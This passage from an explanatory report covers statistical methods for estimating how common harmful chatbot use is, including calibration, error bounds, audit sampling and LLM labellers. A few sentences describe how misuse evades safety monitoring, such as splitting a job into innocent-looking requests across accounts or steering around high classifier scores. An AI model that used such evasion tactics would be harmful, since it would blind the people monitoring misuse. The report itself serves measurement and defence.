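The general argument is short. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of conversation *x*, let *y* be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and let *w*(*x*) be how many times as common that kind of conversation is in the new traffic as in the old. If each kind is as likely to be harmful as before, then

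average of *y* − *s*(*x*) in new traffic = average of *w*(*x*) · (*y* − *s*(*x*)) in old traffic

Ordinary calibration makes the average error zero only when *w* is 1 everywhere. Multicalibration makes it zero for a family of weights, so if the change in traffic belongs to that family, the scores also add up to the right total on the new traffic. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on this kind of transfer.

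*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to measuring prevalence. In its simulation, the bias of standard methods grew as the new population became less like the old one, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two tests on real data, one estimating employment across US states from a large census survey and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries.

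The method is practical for large companies. *MCGrad* (Tax, Perini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Meta, which uses it in hundreds of production models.

But Linder and colleagues warn that the calibration data should cover the main ways populations may differ. If the labelled sample contains no Hindi, nobody can learn from it how to correct the scores for Hindi. A new jailbreak is a harder case, because the old traffic contains no examples of it and *w* would have to be infinite. Rare harm also leaves few examples to learn from, since a group with 10,000 labelled conversations and a prevalence of 0.1% contains only about ten harmful ones.

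Multicalibration also assumes that the probability of harm for each kind of conversation doesn't change over time. If security staff and attackers send identical requests and the number of attackers doubles, the old scores will be too low in every group. A company can avoid this by defining harm by what the text requests rather than who sent it, but this changes what it is measuring.

### A correction on police records

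*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows how much a correction can change a raw count. The researchers wanted to know how often a UK police force deals with people who have mental-health, drug, alcohol or housing problems. A small language model on a secure university computer read 2,977 incident logs in 3,850 segments and judged each segment five times for each problem. The researchers then reviewed 250 segments themselves.

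| Indicator | Raw share of logs | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model often confused alcohol with illegal drugs and treated a single instance of drug use as a sign of longer-term misuse. It also treated almost any mention of someone being away from home, including a hotel or hospital stay, as a sign of homelessness. Substance misuse looks slightly more common than alcohol dependence in the raw figures but is clearly less common after correction.

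Relins and Birks used simulation instead of the Rogan–Gladen formula. They measured how often reviewers kept or changed each label the model gave, then randomly relabelled all the segments with those probabilities 10,000 times. These probabilities are a form of precision, so they would be unsafe to reuse on another force's logs. Here the reviewed segments came from the same logs as the estimate, which removes most of that risk.

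However, the intervals are probably too narrow for the rarer problems. Reviewers agreed with the model on all 171 segments it had cleared of homelessness, so the simulation never added a missed case. But zero misses in 171 segments is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.7%. At that rate, the 2,687 logs that the model had cleared would include about 47 missed cases, raising the estimate from 2.9% to 4.5%, above the top of the published interval.

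This weakness would be far worse for estimates of dangerous chatbot use. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 250 labeled conversations will usually include no harmful ones that the classifier missed, so the corrected estimate will be calculated as if it never misses any.

### Bounds when the error rates are uncertain

A company that can't measure its error rates exactly may still be able to defend limits on them. Suppose it is confident that the false-positive rate is at most *F* and recall is at least *T*. Correct flags alone make up at least *p* · *T* of the traffic, so *q* can't be smaller than that, and

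*p* ≤ *q* / *T*

In the other direction, the classifier can't flag more than all of the harmful conversations and a share *F* of the harmless ones. So *q* ≤ *p* + (1 − *p*) · *F*, which gives

*p* ≥ (*q* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

If the second result is negative, the lower bound is zero. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves these bounds and shows that, for yes-or-no flags, the same information can't narrow the range further.

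| Setting | Flag rate | Limits | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.089% | *f* at most 1%, *t* at least 90% | 0.090% to 1.21% |
| A | 1.089% | *f* at most 1.2%, *t* at least 80% | 0% to 1.36% |
| C | 0.195% | *f* at most 0.15%, *t* at least 90% | 0.045% to 0.22% |

Setting A's range is wide even when both limits equal the true error rates, because the upper bound allows for the possibility that every flag is correct. The range is much narrower if a company can also show that *f* isn't near zero. If *f* is between 0.95% and 1.05% and recall is between 85% and 95%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives its lowest prevalence estimate, 0.042%, when both rates are at their highest, and its highest estimate, 0.165%, when both are at their lowest.

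Bounds also show how much the flag rate must rise to prove that harm has increased. With the limits in the table's first row, this month's lower bound must exceed last month's upper bound of 1.21%. Flags would have to double to about 220,000, which at A's actual error rates would take more than 13 times as much harm. A smaller rise in flags could come from changes in the error rates within the stated limits.

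OpenAI could have published such a range. If 0.07% was its raw flag rate for psychosis or mania, and tests had shown a false-positive rate of at most 0.03% and a recall of at least 50%, the true share of users would be between 0.04% and 0.14%. A range is less impressive than a single number, but readers could have checked how it followed from the tests.

Adding more classifiers doesn't remove the need for such limits. A company might show each conversation to several language models and count their votes. Chen and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the models' errors, any prevalence from 0 to 100% fits any pattern of votes, because harmful and harmless conversations could in principle produce the same pattern. Older methods avoid this problem by assuming that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for models that learn from much the same text. Assuming that harmful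 conversations get at least as many votes on average as harmless ones doesn't help, since the averages could still be equal.

Once a company has tested the models, it should record which ones flagged each conversation, because two flags from reliable models are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones. In a toxicity example with three models, using each model's tested accuracy made the range of possible prevalence about half as wide as counting votes did.

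*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on error rates to produce a single estimate, rather than a range, of how often a language model gives bad answers. People label a small set of answers, and another language model, the judge, labels those and many more. The method then looks for the failure rate and the judge's recall and false-positive rate that together make all these labels most likely, considering only error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the human-labelled set. The usual Rogan–Gladen correction instead treats the measured error rates as exact, so noise in a small labelled set directly affects the result.

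The limits reduce random error but introduce bias if the true rates lie outside them. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels.

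Correction helps little when labels are few and harm is also rare. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the service at setting A would contain, on average, one harmful conversation and about ten false flags. If the classifier caught that one harmful conversation, the 75% interval for recall would run from 35% to 94%, and the interval for the false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 1.5%. Intervals this wide barely constrain the prevalence estimate, which would depend mostly on the single harmful conversation that happened to be in the sample.

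## Audit samples: measuring prevalence without a flagging threshold

A company can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling conversations from the current month, whether or not its classifier flagged them. In an audit sample, every conversation has a known chance of selection, and reviewers label the selected ones. The estimate comes from these labels, and the classifier at most helps choose which conversations to label.

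### Why reviewers must read unflagged conversations

Labels on a random sample of flagged conversations show a classifier's precision but not its recall. At setting A of the hypothetical service, reviewers would get practically the same result whether the classifier had missed 1,000 harmful conversations (90% recall) or 9,000 (50% recall).

Of the 9.9 million conversations that the classifier didn't flag, about one in 9,900 is harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these unflagged conversations would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a harmful one.

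The simplest audit ignores the classifier and draws conversations at random from all traffic. For a standard error equal to a share *r* of the prevalence, the number of labels is

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* · *r*²)

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a standard error of 10% of the estimate, the formula gives 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.01) = 99,900 labels, or about ten months of full-time work at a minute each. The sample would contain only about 100 harmful conversations, and the precision depends on how many of these it contains. For the ten conversations about biological weapons, the formula gives 100 million labels, ten times as many as there are conversations. After adjusting for the limited traffic, reviewers would still have to read about nine in ten of the month's conversations.

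Random sampling still works for rare events, but it needs much more data. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) tested this on website security flaws, some affecting a few hundred domains and others more than 100,000. Estimates for rare flaws needed far larger samples to settle near the true count than estimates for common ones.

### Sampling high-scoring items more often

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a cheaper method that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses every day. Pinterest wants to know what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Its method has four steps:

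1. Give each item a weight, *w* = *C*^ν · (*s*^γ + ε), where *C* is its number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from an existing classifier. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so an item scoring 0.8 gets about eight times the weight of an equally popular item scoring 0.1. The small constant ε keeps every item's weight above zero.
2. Draw items at random, each with a probability *π* equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights.
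3. Label each drawn item as violating (*Y* = 1) or not (*Y* = 0). The score plays no part in the label.
4. Divide each item's views by its selection probability, then compute the violating share: Σ(*C* · *Y*/*π*) / Σ(*C*/*π*).

A chatbot company that counts each conversation once would set *C* to 1.

The last step undoes the bias that the second step introduces. If a harmful conversation has a 1% chance of selection, it counts as 100 conversations when selected and as none otherwise, so on average it counts as one. This works for any chance above zero. If low-scoring conversations had no chance of selection, harm that the classifier doesn't recognise could never enter the estimate.

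The company must also know each conversation's probability of being selected. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI understands people from their past conversations, includes 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether they required memory and 373 found by searching for messages that did. It calculates rates only from the first group, because the pooled messages don't represent ordinary traffic or the traffic that was searched. For the same reason, if investigators find harmful conversations through tips, the company can't add them to its audit sample.

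### What a new classifier does to the estimate

A version with two groups, or strata, shows how this works. Suppose the hypothetical service can afford 10,000 labels. It draws 2,500 from the 108,900 conversations that setting A flags and 7,500 from the 9,891,100 that it doesn't. Each label in the first group stands for 43.56 conversations, and each in the second for about 1,319. On average, reviewers find 206.6 harmful conversations in the first group and 0.758 in the second, so the expected estimate is

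206.6 × 43.56 + 0.758 × 1,319 ≈ 9,000 + 1,000 = 10,000

The service could instead use B or C to divide the same traffic, with the same numbers of labels:

| Setting used to divide traffic | Flags | Harmful found among flagged | Harmful found among unflagged | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108,900 | 207 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 1,300 |
| B | 26,980 | 649 | 2.3 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
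| C | 19,490 | 1,219 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 840 |
| None (random sample) | – | – | – | 10,000 | 3,160 |

Replacing A with B cuts flags by 75% but leaves the expected estimate at 10,000. The estimate's standard error changes because B leaves more harmful conversations in the thinly sampled group. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, the expected estimate would double, while A's flag count would rise by 8%.

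Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that made the risk score progressively worse at separating violating items from the rest. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. When Pinterest updates its real scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side. So far, the width of the interval has changed modestly and the estimate has not shifted.

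This kind of audit measures prevalence better than recall. Under A, almost half of such samples would contain no missed harmful conversations, and the estimate would then be near 9,000. Finding none in 7,500 unflagged conversations is compatible with up to about 3,950 missed harmful conversations in total, so the service could conclude only that recall was probably above about 69%. Sampling by score instead of in two groups should help, because it gives conversations just below the threshold a higher chance of selection than those with the lowest scores.

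Sampling high scores too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. Pinterest checks for this problem using the effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*², where *a* is the number of views each label represents. It equals the number of labels when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single label dominates.

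That diagnostic can miss a loss of precision. In the two-stratum example, the effective sample size is about 7,660 under A and 7,540 under B, but the standard error is 50% larger under B. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violating items in the sample and the width of the interval. The number of violating items would be misleading here because it triples under B even though the estimate is less precise, so the interval width is the safest guide.

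### Pinterest's deployment and its LLM labeller

Pinterest has run the system daily for more than a year, across several policy areas. At the same labelling budget, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5 to 6.5% between two weekly averages. Dobi and colleagues treat this as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. In many policy areas, inconsistent labels and shifts in topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and adding labels doesn't fix either problem.

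A large language model (LLM) does most of the labelling, at about 5% of the cost of human labelling. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, it compares the LLM's results with majority votes of three people and tests the LLM on items labelled by policy experts. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample.

On the experts' items, the labeller's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. Individual models varied much more. In one policy area, their recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single trained reviewer's to 4 points above it. Switching labelling models could therefore change a company's measured prevalence even if the content stayed the same.

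When violations are rare, false positives distort the prevalence estimate more than misses do, whether they come from a labeller or a safety classifier. If 0.1% of items violate the policy, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will label about 0.19% of items as violations, almost double the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall high enough.

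Weighting magnifies the effect of each false positive among low-scoring items. In the two-stratum example under A, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly mark 7.5 of the 7,500 unflagged conversations as harmful. Each stands for 1,319, so together they would add about 9,900 to an estimate that should be 10,000. But a person could catch these errors by reading only about eight conversations. Similarly, when an alert fires, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends experts the violating ones that most influence the estimate.

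Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's measured bias approaches the smallest change the system can detect. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that false-positive rate is about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the labeller's rate is below 0.01%, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless items and find no false positives.

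An audit with an LLM labeller depends on the labeller's own error rates but not on the safety classifier's threshold. If the company keeps its old samples, it can relabel them when the labeller changes, which means re-scoring 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

### Using scores as a stand-in for labels

Pinterest also runs many A/B tests, which show different versions of the site to different groups of users. Labelling a new sample for every group would cost too much. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk score into ten ranges and uses one labelled sample to estimate the prevalence in each. The estimate for each group is the average of these ten values, weighted by the share of the group's views in each range. If 90% of a group's views are in a range with 1% prevalence and 10% are in a range with 20%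 prevalence, the estimate for that group is 2.9%.

They compared the stand-in with LLM labels in two experiments. One filtered out content above a score cutoff, and the other only changed a menu icon. They altered the published figures for confidentiality:

| Change tested | LLM labels, control → treatment | Stand-in, control → treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at a score of 0.70, first category | 3.61% → 2.91% | 3.81% → 2.78% |
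| Filter at a score of 0.10, second category | 1.32% → 1.01% | 1.36% → 0.87% |
| New icon, first category | 3.44% → 3.31% | 3.39% → 3.40% |
| New icon, second category | 1.32% → 1.40% | 1.39% → 1.35% |

Both methods found a significant drop from the filters and no significant drop from the icon, but the stand-in's estimate of the filters' effect was about 50% larger than the labels' estimate. The paper reports that every stand-in estimate fell within the interval from the LLM labels, although the 0.87% estimate is below its interval of 0.91 to 1.11%.

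A likely reason is that the filters act on the same score that the stand-in uses. If a filter removes high-scoring violations and some users then see lower-scoring ones, the stand-in treats those as mostly harmless. Xu and colleagues warn that measuring prevalence with the signals used for enforcement risks "grading our own homework". Chatbot users who learn to avoid high scores would cause the same error.

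A third experiment changed a small subcategory. LLM labels showed a statistically insignificant drop from 3.83% to 3.67%, whereas the stand-in showed a small drop day after day, with a *p*-value near zero. The daily pattern is good evidence that the mix of scores changed, but it is evidence of lower prevalence only if a given score means the same in both groups, which is the fixed-calibration assumption again.

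### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects machine labels with a smaller set of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the machine labels. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

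λ × (average machine label on unchecked items) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on checked items

The second part measures the machine's average error and removes it. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels.

Suppose an LLM with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate labels 100,000 random conversations, and people also label 10,000 of them. The LLM marks about 0.19% of the 100,000 as harmful. In the 10,000 labeled by both, people find about 10 harmful conversations and the LLM marks 19, so the human rate is 0.09 percentage points lower. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.10%, which is the true prevalence.

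But its standard error is about 0.036 percentage points, larger than the 0.032 from the 10,000 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing λ from the data. The best value here is about 0.43, which lowers the standard error to 0.025 points, about the same as 16,000 human labels would give. If the LLM had a tenth as many false positives, the standard error would be about 0.018 points even with λ = 1. For rare harms, the method removes the LLM's bias, but it saves much human work only if the LLM rarely produces false positives.

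### Applying audits to AI conversations

Reviewers may disagree more about a long conversation than about a picture. Even the clinicians in OpenAI's mental-health work often disagreed. A human reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful doubles the estimate, just as an LLM would. Having three people label each conversation helps. A company could then publish one estimate that counts conversations any reviewer considers harmful and another that counts only those all three consider harmful.

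Some harm isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. If an attacker splits a job into 20 requests that each look innocent, reviewers will label all 20 harmless, however large the sample. The company could instead sample accounts and have reviewers read a month of activity from each. If each account had 50 conversations and each conversation took a minute to read, one person would need about four years to review 10,000 accounts. Even then, reviewers would miss an attacker who used a different account for each request.

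Definitions also change, as they did when Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. If a company still has its old sample, reviewers can relabel it under the new rules to see how much of a change in prevalence comes from the new definition. Privacy commitments may require the company to delete the sample before reviewers can do this.

The list of conversations available for sampling may be incomplete as well. OpenAI publishes data on ChatGPT use from a random sample of 100,000 conversations a month. The sample excludes people who opted out of model training, users who give their age as under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Those exclusions may suit a study of ordinary use, but an audit of harm that left out banned users would miss many of the people it was meant to count. Its estimate could fall simply because the company banned more of them.

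### Traffic that the provider doesn't keep

Under zero data retention, a provider processes business customers' prompts and replies without storing them. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results under these agreements, so it can calculate a flag rate for this traffic, but it cannot later label a sample of the conversations. OpenAI also excludes these customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. Consumer chats are easier to audit because Anthropic already stores them.

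Leaving out conversations from customers with zero retention can bias the estimate badly. Suppose these conversations make up 20% of the total, and an audit of the other 80% finds a prevalence of 0.1%. The overall prevalence is 0.28% if harm is ten times as common in the missing conversations, and 0.08% if they contain no harm.

Both companies are developing ways to monitor this traffic without reading it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers store conversations in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems look for misuse over time. Flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Kovacs reported in November that the system had entered public beta (*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system. OpenAI learns the type of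 activity behind an alert but doesn't see the conversation unless the customer shares it.

These systems could support an audit if they also labelled a random sample of unflagged conversations and returned only the totals. Customers would have to do the human checks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers already have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. They may not want to read thousands of ordinary conversations too. Without those checks, the provider's estimate would come from an LLM labeller whose false-positive rate on this traffic nobody had measured.

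### Which developers publish estimates with error bars

Anthropic has published the closest example, though it doesn't measure misuse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often conversations might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, using a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model picked out the 7% that seemed relevant, and a larger one rated those. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, in 0.048% of all conversations (95% interval 0.045 to 0.052%).

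That interval covers only sampling error. The 0.048% corresponds to about 720 conversations, and if false detections made up 0.02% of the sample, about 300 of the 720 would be wrong. The researchers refined the classifier for this outcome on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious mistakes during that search, but this can't show that the false positive rate is as low as 0.02%. For the main severity ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations, and the larger model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time. The small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe.

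Sharma, McCain and colleagues caution against treating their figures as high-precision estimates. The small model also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the results don't measure how common attempted misuse is. Because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, the researchers had to look for trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The rates rose over the year, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

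OpenAI published its mental-health percentages without error bars. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes estimating how often its models misbehave in 19 ways, using an LLM judge and roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model. These estimates cover the models' behaviour, not how many users attempt harm. Pinterest, whose method is the best documented, keeps its prevalence levels confidential.

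As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to regularly publish an estimate of attempted misuse from an audit sample, with error bars that include labelling mistakes. Outsiders can't easily produce such an estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) can set a lower bound on many harms by counting news reports, but for most of those harms, the number of conversations that took place isn't public.
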